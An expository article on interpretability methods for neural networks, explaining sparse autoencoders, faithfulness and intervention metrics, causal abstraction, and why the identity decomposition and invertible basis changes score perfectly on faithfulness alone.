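# The identity decomposition, and why faithfulness alone cannot define a good decomposition of a neural network

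## Decompositions of network activations and how their faithfulness is measured

A neural network turns an input, such as text or an image, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new one. The list that a layer produces for one image or one token (a word or piece of a word) is its *activation vector*, and each number in the list is the activation of one *neuron*. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers do. Much of their work starts from a *decomposition*, a rule that rewrites the activation vector as a combination of parts that they hope people can understand one at a time.

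Researchers judge a decomposition largely by its *faithfulness*. They substitute it for the original and measure how closely it reproduces the network's activations, outputs or responses to interventions. A decomposition should be faithful, but the *identity decomposition*, whose parts are the original neurons unchanged, is perfectly faithful and we learn nothing from it. A good decomposition must therefore meet some further criterion, which is surprisingly hard to specify.

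### Why researchers look past the neurons

Most language models are transformers, and a transformer offers several places to read off an activation vector. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both blocks add their results to a running total, the residual stream. Inside the MLP the vector expands to a longer list, a nonlinear function acts on each number of that list by itself, and the result shrinks back to the old length. Strictly, the numbers in the longer list are the MLP's neurons, though people use the word for the coordinates of any activation vector. (The difference matters for judging neurons as parts, because the nonlinearity gives the longer list a *privileged basis*, a set of axes that the architecture itself treats differently from rotated ones.)

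Neurons are the obvious candidates for the parts of a decomposition. If a neuron is strongly active whenever the text contains the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards blue things when someone increases its activation, one can label it "blue". Early researchers hoped to find neurons like this, and some exist. But later studies found many neurons that respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They call a neuron *polysemantic* if its activation is large for two distinct concepts and interventions on it affect the network's behaviour on both. An accurate label for such a neuron has to list more than one concept.

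The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by using directions that are not perpendicular. (A feature here is a direction in activation space that corresponds to some concept.) A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can therefore give each of $m$ features its own direction even when $m$ is much larger than $d$. The resulting interference between features stays tolerable as long as few of them are active at once. Many feature directions then have a component along each neuron's axis, so we would expect neurons to be polysemantic.

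Polysemantic neurons do not necessarily imply superposition. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the features did not outnumber the neurons, and they still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

### Encoders, decoders and the sparse autoencoder

A decomposition of activation vectors has two halves. An *encoder* $E$ takes the activation vector $x$ and returns a list of strengths $z$, and a *decoder* $D$ takes the strengths and returns a rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$:

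$$z = E(x), \qquad \hat{x} = D(z).$$

The difference $x - \hat{x}$ is the *reconstruction error*. In most of the decompositions that matter here the decoder is linear, so that the rebuilt vector is a weighted sum of fixed directions plus a constant:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} z_j d_j + b.$$

Each pair of a direction $d_j$ and its strength $z_j$ is a *latent*, and the full set of directions is the *dictionary*. *L0* is the number of non-zero strengths, averaged over inputs.

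Nothing so far fixes the number of latents. A classic autoencoder has far fewer latents than its input has dimensions, so it has to compress (Peng, Movva et al., 2026, *Position*). A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) can instead have a dictionary much larger than the number of neurons, but only a few latents may be active on any one input. The idea is that a single sentence touches on only a handful of the huge number of concepts in a whole corpus.

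The standard encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix, adds a constant and applies a function that sets many of the results to exactly zero, the simplest being ReLU, which zeroes everything negative. Training then adjusts encoder and decoder together to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1\right].$$

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the strengths, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. If $\lambda$ were zero, an autoencoder with a dictionary this large could minimize the loss by copying its input.

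Penalising L0, the number of active latents, would be more direct, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimise it. Training penalises the sum of the latents' absolute strengths instead, which has side effects covered in the discussion of sparsity. Designers usually also fix every decoder direction at length one, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. The *TopK* variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest strengths for each input.

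In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. The dictionary has 73,728 latents, 32 for each number in the activation vector, and L0 ranges from 80 to 320 depending on the setting.

Neuroscientists used sparse codes to decompose natural images in the 1990s. Researchers applied SAEs to small language models in 2023 and had scaled them to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 by 2024. In two large evaluations from 2025, by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, SAEs failed to beat simple baselines at detecting a known concept or steering a model towards one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made SAEs a lower priority in response. Peng and colleagues, who review both evaluations, maintain that SAEs remain strong tools for finding concepts nobody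 specified beforehand. The survey by Barez and colleagues treats SAEs as standard tools with systematic failure modes, which seems a fair description of their current status.

### Scoring the reconstruction

Suppose a layer has two neurons, the data consist of four activation vectors, and the dictionary has three unit-length directions, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation vector with each direction and keeps only the largest result, as a TopK SAE with $K = 1$ does.

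| Activation vector | Active latent | Rebuilt vector | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | first, at 4 | (4, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 4) | second, at 4 | (0, 4) | 0 |
| (4, 4) | third, at 5.6 | (3.36, 4.48) | 0.64 |
| (0, 0) | none | (0, 0) | 0 |

The *mean squared error* is the average of the last column, 0.16. That number means little alone, because doubling every activation would quadruple it. *Explained variance* removes the dependence on scale by comparing the error with that of a lazy rival that always guesses the average activation vector $\bar{x}$:

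$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|_2^2}.$$

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the average vector, and 1 means it is perfect. In the example, the average vector is (2, 2) and every data point lies at a squared distance of 8 from it, so the score is $1 - 0.16/8 = 0.98$. Many papers report the remainder, here 2%, as the *fraction of variance unexplained*.

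Even an SAE that explains 98% of the variance can reconstruct most directions poorly if a few directions hold most of the variance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied language models in which a few coordinates take enormous values at a few token positions. In the middle layers of these models, a single direction can hold up to 99.9% of the variance, so an SAE that reconstructs it well can score highly even if it reconstructs the rest badly. The SAEs they trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. The total unexplained fraction is an average over directions, weighted by each direction's share of the variance. When one direction holds a share $w_1$ and the SAE reconstructs it almost exactly, the total therefore understates the error elsewhere by a factor of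 about $1/(1-w_1)$. That factor is roughly 890 for Qwen and a little over three for Gemma-2-9B, where the share is 70%.

A second kind of score ignores the shape of the activations and looks at what the network does with them. The experimenter runs the network, cuts out the activation vector at one layer, splices in the rebuilt one and lets the remaining layers finish. The network's loss (the cross-entropy, which is higher the less probability the network gave to the token that actually came next) will usually go up. The share of performance that survives, often called *loss recovered*, is

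$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{rebuilt}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ablated}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{original}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ablated}}},$$

where the ablated loss comes from wiping the activation vector out altogether. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) fixes the ends of the scale explicitly. Replacing the vector with zeros scores 0%, and the identity function, which hands the vector on untouched, scores 100%.

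With made-up losses of 2.0 for the original network, 2.4 after splicing and 10 after zeroing, the score is $(2.4 - 10)/(2.0 - 10) = 95\%$. The score depends on the baseline. Barez and colleagues also allow mean ablation, which replaces the activation vector with its average, and if that gave a loss of 6, the same SAE would score 90%. A network can also be considerably worse after splicing despite a score of 95%. Here the loss rises by 0.4 (in natural logarithms), so the network gives the correct next token, on a geometric average, about two thirds of the probability it gave before. It is therefore useful to report the rise in loss too, as Delisle and Tan do under the name *splice cost*. Papers now tend to report both families of score. For example, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the change in the language model's loss as its main measure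 and explained variance as a secondary one.

### Testing by intervention

Splicing replaces the whole vector at once, so it gives little information about any single part. The experimenter can examine a single part with an *intervention test*, which changes that part, lets the rest of the computation run as usual, and checks whether the network responds as the decomposition predicts.

Suppose a researcher claims that a certain latent carries the grammatical number of the subject. Given "The parents", the network should continue with "are". To test the claim, the researcher runs the network on "The parents" but replaces the latent's value with its value from a run on "The parent". If the claim is right, the network should become more likely to continue with "is". If the output doesn't change, that is evidence against the claim, and if unrelated outputs change too, the latent does more than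 carry grammatical number. Swapping values between inputs in this way is called an *interchange intervention*, while setting a part to zero or to its average is called *ablation*.

Intervention is also how researchers judge a *circuit*, a subset of a network's parts, with their connections, claimed to produce a given behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the normalised definitions. Let $M$ be the whole network, $C$ the circuit and $\overline{C}$ everything outside it. To run the circuit alone, they set every part in $\overline{C}$ to its average over a dataset. They then need a number $m$ for how strongly the behaviour shows up, and for subject and verb agreement they use the network's raw score (logit) for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. Writing $m(\varnothing)$ for the value with every part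 ablated:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[m(C) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}\,[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]}, \qquad \text{completeness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}\,[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]}.$$

Suppose the whole network scores 5, the fully ablated one 1, the circuit alone 4.6, and the network without the circuit 1.8. Faithfulness is then $3.6/4 = 0.9$ and completeness is $0.8/4 = 0.2$. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, because it scores the same as the whole network, and the network without it scores the same as the fully ablated one. Lower completeness is therefore better, which confuses people, especially because Barez and colleagues use the same word for how much of a behaviour the identified parts explain, where higher is better. They add that in practice a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the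 same time, and that it typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws a distinction that applies to all of these tests. An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it yields the same outputs as the network, and *explanatory faithfulness* if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer. Behavioural faithfulness does not guarantee explanatory faithfulness, since two programs can sort a list identically by different methods. Explanatory faithfulness is the better standard, but it does not rule out the identity decomposition, which uses the network's own activations as its intermediate steps.

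### What a high score leaves undecided

SAEs with similar scores on these measures can differ several-fold in how many of the true features they recover. Korznikov and colleagues showed this on artificial activations, where the true features were known. Each activation vector had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of 3,200 random feature directions, some of them common and most rare. They trained four kinds of SAE on these vectors, each with the correct dictionary size and the correct L0. All four reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

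Synthetic data of this kind has a true dictionary by construction, but a real network may not have one. On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary SAEs with restricted ones, in which they held the directions or activation patterns at or near random values. The restricted SAEs explained less variance (0.79 against 0.85), but they scored about the same on a causal editing test (0.73 against 0.72) and nearly as well on automated ratings of interpretability (0.87 against 0.90). The more likely explanation is that the tests are too easy to pass, though random directions in a large enough dictionary may also be better parts than previously assumed.

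Barez and colleagues respond to problems like these by asking for evaluation on more dimensions, including stability across training runs and usefulness to human readers, and they hold that no single dimension is enough. This is good advice for comparing two SAEs, but it doesn't settle which of these properties a decomposition must have to count as good. The untouched neurons are already perfectly faithful, so a good decomposition needs something more, perhaps few active parts, a short description, or parts that people can understand. It is also unclear whether any such requirement would single out one decomposition from all those that are equally faithful.

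## Why the original neurons and every invertible basis change score perfectly

The untouched neurons get the top score on every measure of faithfulness described so far, and a vast number of other decompositions tie with them. The argument has three premises:

1. A faithfulness score depends only on how well the decomposition reproduces the original.
2. The neurons reproduce the original exactly, and so does any *invertible basis change*, which multiplies the activation vector by a matrix that one can undo exactly.
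3. Some of these decompositions explain the network much better than others.

The first two premises imply that the neurons and all their invertible basis changes receive the same perfect score. Given the third, we can't use the score to determine which of them is the better explanation.

### Working through the premises

For a basis change with an invertible matrix $M$, the encoder multiplies by $M$ and the decoder multiplies by its inverse:

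$$E(x) = Mx, \qquad D(z) = M^{-1}z, \qquad D(E(x)) = M^{-1}Mx = x.$$

The identity decomposition is the case where $M$ leaves every vector as it is.

Take the activation vector $x = (3, 1)$ and the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The strengths are $3 + 1 = 4$ and $3 - 1 = 2$. The inverse of this particular matrix is $M/2$, so the decoder returns $(4+2)/2 = 3$ and $(4-2)/2 = 1$, which is the original vector. As a weighted sum of directions, the calculation is

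$$4\,(0.5, 0.5) + 2\,(0.5, -0.5) = (2, 2) + (1, -1) = (3, 1).$$

The neurons write the same vector as $3\,(1, 0) + 1\,(0, 1)$. The reconstruction error is zero both times.

This calculation holds for every $x$. An SAE may reconstruct activations well on its training text and badly on unfamiliar text, but an invertible basis change reconstructs every activation vector exactly, so changing the test set would not distinguish one basis from another.

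There are many such matrices. The activation vectors of Gemma-2-2B, which Korznikov and colleagues used in their tests, have 2,304 entries, so $M$ has about 5.3 million. A matrix filled in at random is invertible with probability one. Some of these matrices differ only trivially, by rescaling or reordering the same parts, but treating those as equivalent removes only 2,304 of the 5.3 million free numbers, all from rescaling.

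The third premise is that bases can differ in the quality of their parts while the score stays the same. Suppose the first neuron tracks how blue a described scene is and the second tracks how many objects are in it. After the basis change above, the first latent tracks blueness plus the number of objects, and the second tracks blueness minus the number of objects. Someone who sees the first latent at 4 can't tell one very blue object from three faintly blue ones without also looking at the second latent. Here the neurons are the better explanation. In another network, the neurons could be the mixtures and the basis change could separate them, so the argument doesn't require the neurons to be bad parts.

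The fact that all these codes carry exactly the same information is not a good reason to deny the third premise. If information were all that mattered, the raw activations would already be a complete explanation of the network, and interpretability researchers would have nothing left to do. Camburu (2020) made an early version of this point in her doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*. A neural network is a composition of functions, so one could explain any prediction by writing out the full chain of functions that the network applied to the input. That explanation, she wrote, "would not be of any use to a human". She treats ease of interpretation and faithfulness as separate requirements for an explanation.

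The tie is exact only if the computer doesn't round. The matrix with rows $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 1.0001)$ is invertible, and it turns $(3, 1)$ into $(4, 4.0001)$. A computer that kept three decimal places would store $(4, 4.000)$, and undoing the matrix would then give $(4, 0)$ instead of $(3, 1)$. Real computers keep more digits, but at any fixed precision, some invertible matrices are close enough to being non-invertible to cause the same failure. Rounding removes very little of the problem, though, because matrices that only rotate the vector don't magnify errors in this way, and it takes about 2.65 million numbers to specify a rotation in 2,304 dimensions. If we did let tiny rounding errors break the tie, the identity would score best, because it involves no arithmetic.

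### An SAE that copies its input

An SAE with a ReLU encoder can't output $Mx$ directly, because ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. It can still copy its input if it has two latents per neuron. One latent of each pair responds when the neuron's activation is positive and the other responds when it is negative:

$$x_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) - \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

In matrix form, with $d$ neurons and $2d$ latents, the rows of the encoder are those of the identity matrix $I$ followed by those of $-I$. The columns of the decoder are also those of $I$ followed by those of $-I$. For $x = (3, -1)$ the encoder computes $(3, -1, -3, 1)$, ReLU turns this into $(3, 0, 0, 1)$, and the decoder returns

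$$3\,(1, 0) + 0\,(0, 1) + 0\,(-1, 0) + 1\,(0, -1) = (3, -1).$$

Every decoder direction has length one, so this SAE also satisfies the usual constraint on the dictionary. The same construction works for any other basis, with $M$ and $-M$ in the encoder and $M^{-1}$ and $-M^{-1}$ in the decoder, once we rescale the decoder directions to length one.

Within each pair, exactly one latent is active unless the activation is zero, so L0 is about $d$. On Gemma-2-2B the copy would need only 4,608 latents, a small fraction of the dictionary size that Korznikov and colleagues used. But about 2,304 of them would be active at a time, at least seven times as many as in their SAEs.

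Without the sparsity penalty, the copied neurons reach a training loss of zero, as does every copied basis change. Gradient descent could therefore land on any of these solutions. Any bias towards particular bases that isn't an accident of initialisation has to come from the sparsity term.

### Splicing, interventions, circuits and weights

Mean squared error and explained variance are not the only measures of faithfulness, so the argument needs checking against the others.

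If the rebuilt vector equals the original, splicing it into the network doesn't change what the remaining layers compute. The loss therefore stays the same, and loss recovered is 100% whichever baseline is used.

Interventions seem more promising, because the experimenter changes one part at a time and the choice of parts ought to matter. Take the code $(4, 2)$ again and set the second latent to zero. The decoder turns $(4, 0)$ into $(2, 2)$, and the network carries on from there. If we now ask whether the network rewritten in the new basis responds to this change as the original does, the answer must be yes, since both run the same computation from the same vector. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) gives the general result. Let $N$ be the network, $I$ an intervention on it, $T$ an invertible change of variables, and $N_T$ and $I^T$ the network and the intervention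 rewritten in the new variables. Then

$$T(\text{Solve}(N^I)) = \text{Solve}(N_T^{I^T}).$$

One can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate both the network and the intervention first and then run the translated version. Both procedures always give the same result. As the paper points out, we can't infer from this where in the network a given high-level variable sits.

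An intervention test can fail if the researcher labels a part, for example by claiming that the second latent carries grammatical number. But the failure refutes only the label, and the researcher can always replace it with a longer, more accurate one. For a polysemantic neuron, the accurate label may be a long list, but it will pass. So interventions are good at catching false labels, but they don't catch parts whose true labels are unreadable.

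The whole network is a trivial circuit. Running it reproduces all of the behaviour. Nothing lies outside it, so running the rest of the network reproduces none. The whole network therefore has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, the scores of a perfect circuit.

Explaining predictions by picking out input words raises the same problem. Camburu describes a made-up sentiment model that gives a film review a score of 0.7 because it contains the word "nice". The word "nice" alone is sufficient for that score, but so is the entire review. The definition of a *minimal sufficient subset* excludes the entire review by requiring that no smaller part of the subset is also sufficient.

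Some methods split a network's weights into pieces and leave its activations alone. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, call such a split faithful if the pieces add up to the original weights. This is a stricter standard than matching the network's behaviour, since two networks with different weights can behave identically. It is nevertheless very easy to meet. For example,

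$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 7 & -5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -5 & 5 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A decomposition with a random first piece scores perfectly if the second piece makes up the difference. Giving each neuron its own piece also scores perfectly, as does leaving all the weights in a single piece. Braun and colleagues grant that a neuron-by-neuron description is "a perfectly accurate account of the network's behavior", but object that it is unnecessarily long and that its parts are polysemantic. They therefore also require that the network need few pieces on any one input and that each piece be simple.

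### Comparing the network with an algorithm

All of these tests compare the network with a rewritten version of itself. *Causal abstraction* is the framework for a stricter kind of test, in which the researcher writes down an algorithm in advance and checks whether the network carries it out.

Consider a task in which the input has four parts, $x_1$ to $x_4$, and the network must compute $(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. One algorithm for this checks the left pair, checks the right pair, and then compares the two results. To find out whether a network does the same thing, the researcher picks a layer and proceeds as follows:

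1. Apply an invertible function, the *alignment map*, to the activation vector. This gives a new list of coordinates of the same length. Assign some of them to one of the algorithm's intermediate variables, such as "the left pair matches".
2. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and overwrite the base's assigned coordinates with the source's.
3. Undo the alignment map and let the network finish.
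4. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and check whether the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of cases in which the network's output agrees with the causal model's. Researchers usually don't know the right alignment map, so they find one by gradient descent.

The original neurons can fail this test. Using them means leaving the activation vector as it is, so the test succeeds only if some particular set of neurons holds the variable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, tried three kinds of alignment map on a small network that solves the equality task with over 99% accuracy. The simplest was the identity map, combined with a search for the best neurons. Next came linear maps that rotate or reflect the activation vector. The most flexible was a *reversible network*, a neural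 network that one can run backwards exactly. (Each of its layers splits the vector into two halves, adds some function of the second half to the first, and then adds some function of the new first half to the second. Subtracting in the opposite order undoes this, however complicated the functions are.)

The identity map generally did worst. Linear maps did better, but their accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, as earlier work had found. Someone who used only linear maps would conclude that the network holds these variables in an accessible form only in its early layers. With the reversible network, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer.

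So this test does separate one basis from another, which a reconstruction score can't do. But it does so only while the researcher limits the choice of maps. Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a limit the test is empty. Any algorithm that solves the task will match any network that solves it, provided that:

- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and digital images;
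- different inputs always produce different activation vectors, at every layer;
- at every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that leads to it;
- the network is deep and wide enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer;
- the network gives the right answers.

The proof builds the required answers into the alignment map. Suppose two inputs produce the activation vectors $h_1$ and $h_2$. An alignment map can send $h_1$ to $(1, 1)$ and $h_2$ to $(2, 2)$, so that either coordinate alone identifies the input. Overwriting the first coordinate of the first input with that of the second gives $(2, 1)$. No input produces this pair, so we can choose the activation vector that the inverse map returns for it so that the network gives whatever answer the hypothesised algorithm calls for. The same construction works for all the other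 combinations of coordinates and for any other algorithm. The theorem covers only swaps between values that arise from real inputs, but those are the swaps researchers make in practice.

The assumptions seem mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that in transformers with random weights, different inputs produce different activation vectors with probability one, again ignoring rounding. They also cite work that found that language models are rarely unable to produce a word in practice, though there are theoretical reasons why this might happen.

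The more worrying results are from networks that can't do the task, which the theorem doesn't cover. On the equality task, the most flexible alignment map reached over 80% interchange-intervention accuracy on a network with random weights. A second experiment used Pythia models (a suite of open language models) with between 31 and 410 million parameters. In this task, the model reads a text such as "Ana and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to" and must continue with "Ana". The hypothesised algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Randomly initialised models of every size reached 100% alignment with this algorithm. A model with random weights has learned nothing about the task, so any competence the test detected must have come from the alignment map.

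Simpler maps reached near-perfect accuracy only later in training. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task around training step 3,000. A reversible network with eight layers gave near-perfect accuracy at every stage of training, even at the start, but reversible networks with one or two layers reached it only as training went on. Linear maps came close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. These results suggest that training may put the variable into a simpler form, and that the simplest map that works may be informative even though accuracy alone is not. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say that they can't justify it formally.

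Researchers also can't always find the maps that exist. An alternative algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first part of the input into its intermediate variable, stayed at about 50%, roughly chance, with all three kinds of map. Further tests suggested that the reversible network was too small for this algorithm. When the language-model experiment used different names for training and testing, the alignment map failed on the new names. Testing on inputs that differ in kind from the training inputs is therefore a useful safeguard, but an incomplete one, because the maps in the main experiments did work on unseen inputs with familiar names.

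Researchers had the same dispute about *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a concept off a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can memorise the concept itself, so high accuracy may reflect the probe rather than the network. Researchers tried checking how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, plotting accuracy against complexity, and measuring the probe's description length, but according to Sutter and colleagues, none of these methods settled the dispute.

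### Do linear maps solve the problem?

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) treat the choice of permitted maps as part of what it means for a system to implement an algorithm. They noted that nobody knew of a pretrained language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, though this depends somewhat on how "non-linear" is defined. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which Sutter and colleagues count as a non-linear representation, while Geiger and colleagues cite the same research as evidence of features that are linear but need more than one dimension.

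Linear maps can also produce false positives, even if the linear assumption is right. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment. A competent English language model picks a plural verb when the subject is plural, regardless of the subject's gender. If we add one neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, the model behaves exactly as before because the neuron can't influence anything. But an alignment map can still use that neuron.

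Suppose the first coordinate is this gender neuron, $-1$ for a man and $+1$ for a woman, and the second is the model's real direction for grammatical number, with a plural verb when it is above zero. "The man" sits at $(-1, -0.4)$ and "the woman" at $(1, -0.4)$, so both correctly get a singular verb. The alignment map treats the diagonal direction, halfway between the two axes, as its variable. The two inputs differ by $(1, 1)$ along the diagonal, so overwriting the man's value with the woman's moves "the man" to $(0, 0.6)$, and the verb becomes plural. The opposite swap moves "the woman" to $(0, -1.4)$, and the verb stays singular. A researcher would wrongly conclude from these swaps that the model uses a rule by which female subjects take plural verbs.

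Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. It needs a direction that separates the inputs into two groups and another direction that steers the output, and the two need have nothing to do with each other. They prove that an invertible linear map can join the two whenever the groups are tight and far enough apart. The map has to amplify the difference between the groups until it is large enough to push any input across to the other output. But it amplifies differences within each group by the same factor, and these mustn't push anything across. The condition is therefore

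$$\frac{\text{distance from the inputs to the output boundary}}{\text{spread within a group}} > \frac{\text{largest push required}}{\text{distance between the groups}}.$$

They prove a similar result, with stricter conditions, for maps that only rotate.

A rotation followed by a linear map on just two of the rotated coordinates also finds parasites in real models. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, this was enough to make the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. Addition is the more troubling case. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a published benchmark had proposed that it uses a "carry the one" variable, which rotations alone had failed to find. The rotation followed by a linear map did find it. Swapping in the carry value from $18 + 11$, which needs no carry, should change the answer to $27 + 64$ from 91 to 81, and interventions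 of this kind worked with high accuracy.

Yet the model doesn't seem to use the variable. In a plot of the two coordinates, the inputs separated along one diagonal and the outputs along the other, perpendicular to it. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions lined up. Deleting the plane from the model lowered its accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at about 99.1%. Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 45 require a carry, so a model that depended on this plane for carrying should have lost far more than 0.3 points. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing component, as the paper notes, so the deletion is strong evidence but not proof. Llama may also have a carry variable stored somewhere else, perhaps non-linearly.

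Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as an illusion. Makelov and colleagues had described a similar effect in 2024, in which the direction that separates the inputs has no influence on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can partly overlap with directions of that kind, so an intervention that relies on them isn't automatically unfaithful. Sutter, Yao and colleagues base their argument on the two directions being causally unrelated, whether or not either one influences the output. That argument is convincing for gender and verb number, which nobody thinks are connected in English. It is harder to apply to a feature like carrying, where we don't know beforehand what the model does and the test was meant to find out.

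### Two different failures

The identity decomposition and the unrestricted alignment map both pass tests that they should fail. Everything that follows from the identity decomposition is true, but a researcher who reports the neurons tells us nothing new. An unrestricted alignment map lets a researcher report false things, such as that a model with random weights computes who received a gift.

The two problems also need different remedies. No check on truth, however strict, will rule out the neurons, so the identity calls for a second requirement on the decomposition itself, such as having few active parts or a short description. False alignments call for better checks on whether a claim is true, such as using a narrower family of maps, testing on unfamiliar inputs, or deleting the supposed variable to see whether the network still works without it. A preference for simplicity doesn't necessarily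 help with false alignments. The carry variable in Llama consists of two dimensions and a linear map, which is about as simple as explanations of language models get, and it still appears to be wrong.

### The constant

Simplicity alone cannot define a good decomposition either. A decomposition that ignores its input and always returns the average activation vector has no active latents, so its L0 is zero and no SAE can be sparser. Describing it takes only one vector, however many inputs there are. But its explained variance is 0, because that score measures improvement over this guess. If we spliced it into a language model at every token, the later layers would receive the same vector for "The parents" as for "The parent", and the model could no longer match the verb to its subject.

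The other kinds of decomposition have their own version of this. The empty circuit is the smallest possible, and it scores 0 on faithfulness and 1 on completeness, the opposite of the whole network on both. For weights, the equivalent is setting every weight to zero, which Braun and colleagues describe as a "null mechanism". They expect a network's real mechanisms to lie between that and the complete set of weights. A measure of simplicity will always favour the null end, so a good decomposition still has to be faithful, whatever second requirement is added.

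## Whether the original neurons are a bad decomposition

The argument against relying on faithfulness alone holds whether or not the original neurons are a bad decomposition. Most people assume they are, and researchers built SAEs largely on that assumption. But it is an empirical claim about trained networks, and some recent evidence counts against it. The answer also depends on whether "the original neurons" means the activations inside an MLP or those in the residual stream.

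### Where the architecture picks out the neurons

In its simplest form, an MLP consists of two matrices and, between them, the function $g$ that acts on each number separately:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}}\, x).$$

If $g$ were the identity function, we could replace $W_{\text{in}}$ with $RW_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $W_{\text{out}}R^\top$ for any rotation $R$. The two rotations would cancel, so the network would still compute the same function but with different neurons, and we would have no reason to prefer either set.

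A real $g$ prevents this, because rotating before $g$ isn't the same as rotating after it. For example, suppose we apply a ReLU and a 45-degree rotation to the vector $(1, -1)$. Rotating first gives $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives $(1, 0)$, which the rotation turns into $(0.71, 0.71)$. Most current language models use *gated* MLPs, in which each neuron is the product of two numbers, one of which has passed through SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. *GaugeQuant* (2026) explains that a rotation fails there because SiLU and the multiplication each work on one coordinate at a time. The remaining harmless changes are minor ones, such as reordering the neurons. In this sense, MLP neurons are a privileged basis.

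A privileged basis does not make the neurons more faithful than a rotated basis, since a researcher can still rotate the activations after the nonlinearity and undo the rotation before $W_{\text{out}}$. But the network applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, not to each rotated component. This somewhat favors representing one feature with one neuron, since the nonlinearity can then suppress weak values of that feature without affecting the others. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) accordingly describes neurons as more likely than arbitrary directions to be meaningful on their own. This is only a tendency, and superposition counteracts it.

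The residual stream is different. Attention blocks and MLPs read from it and write to it through matrices, and no nonlinearity acts on its coordinates one by one. In many models, each block first rescales the stream to a standard length:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\|x\|_2/\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(Rx) = R\,\text{RMSNorm}(x).$$

The second equation holds because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length. So we can rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a transformer that computes exactly the same function, as *ARO* (2026) sets out. The stream's original coordinates are therefore one choice among infinitely many.

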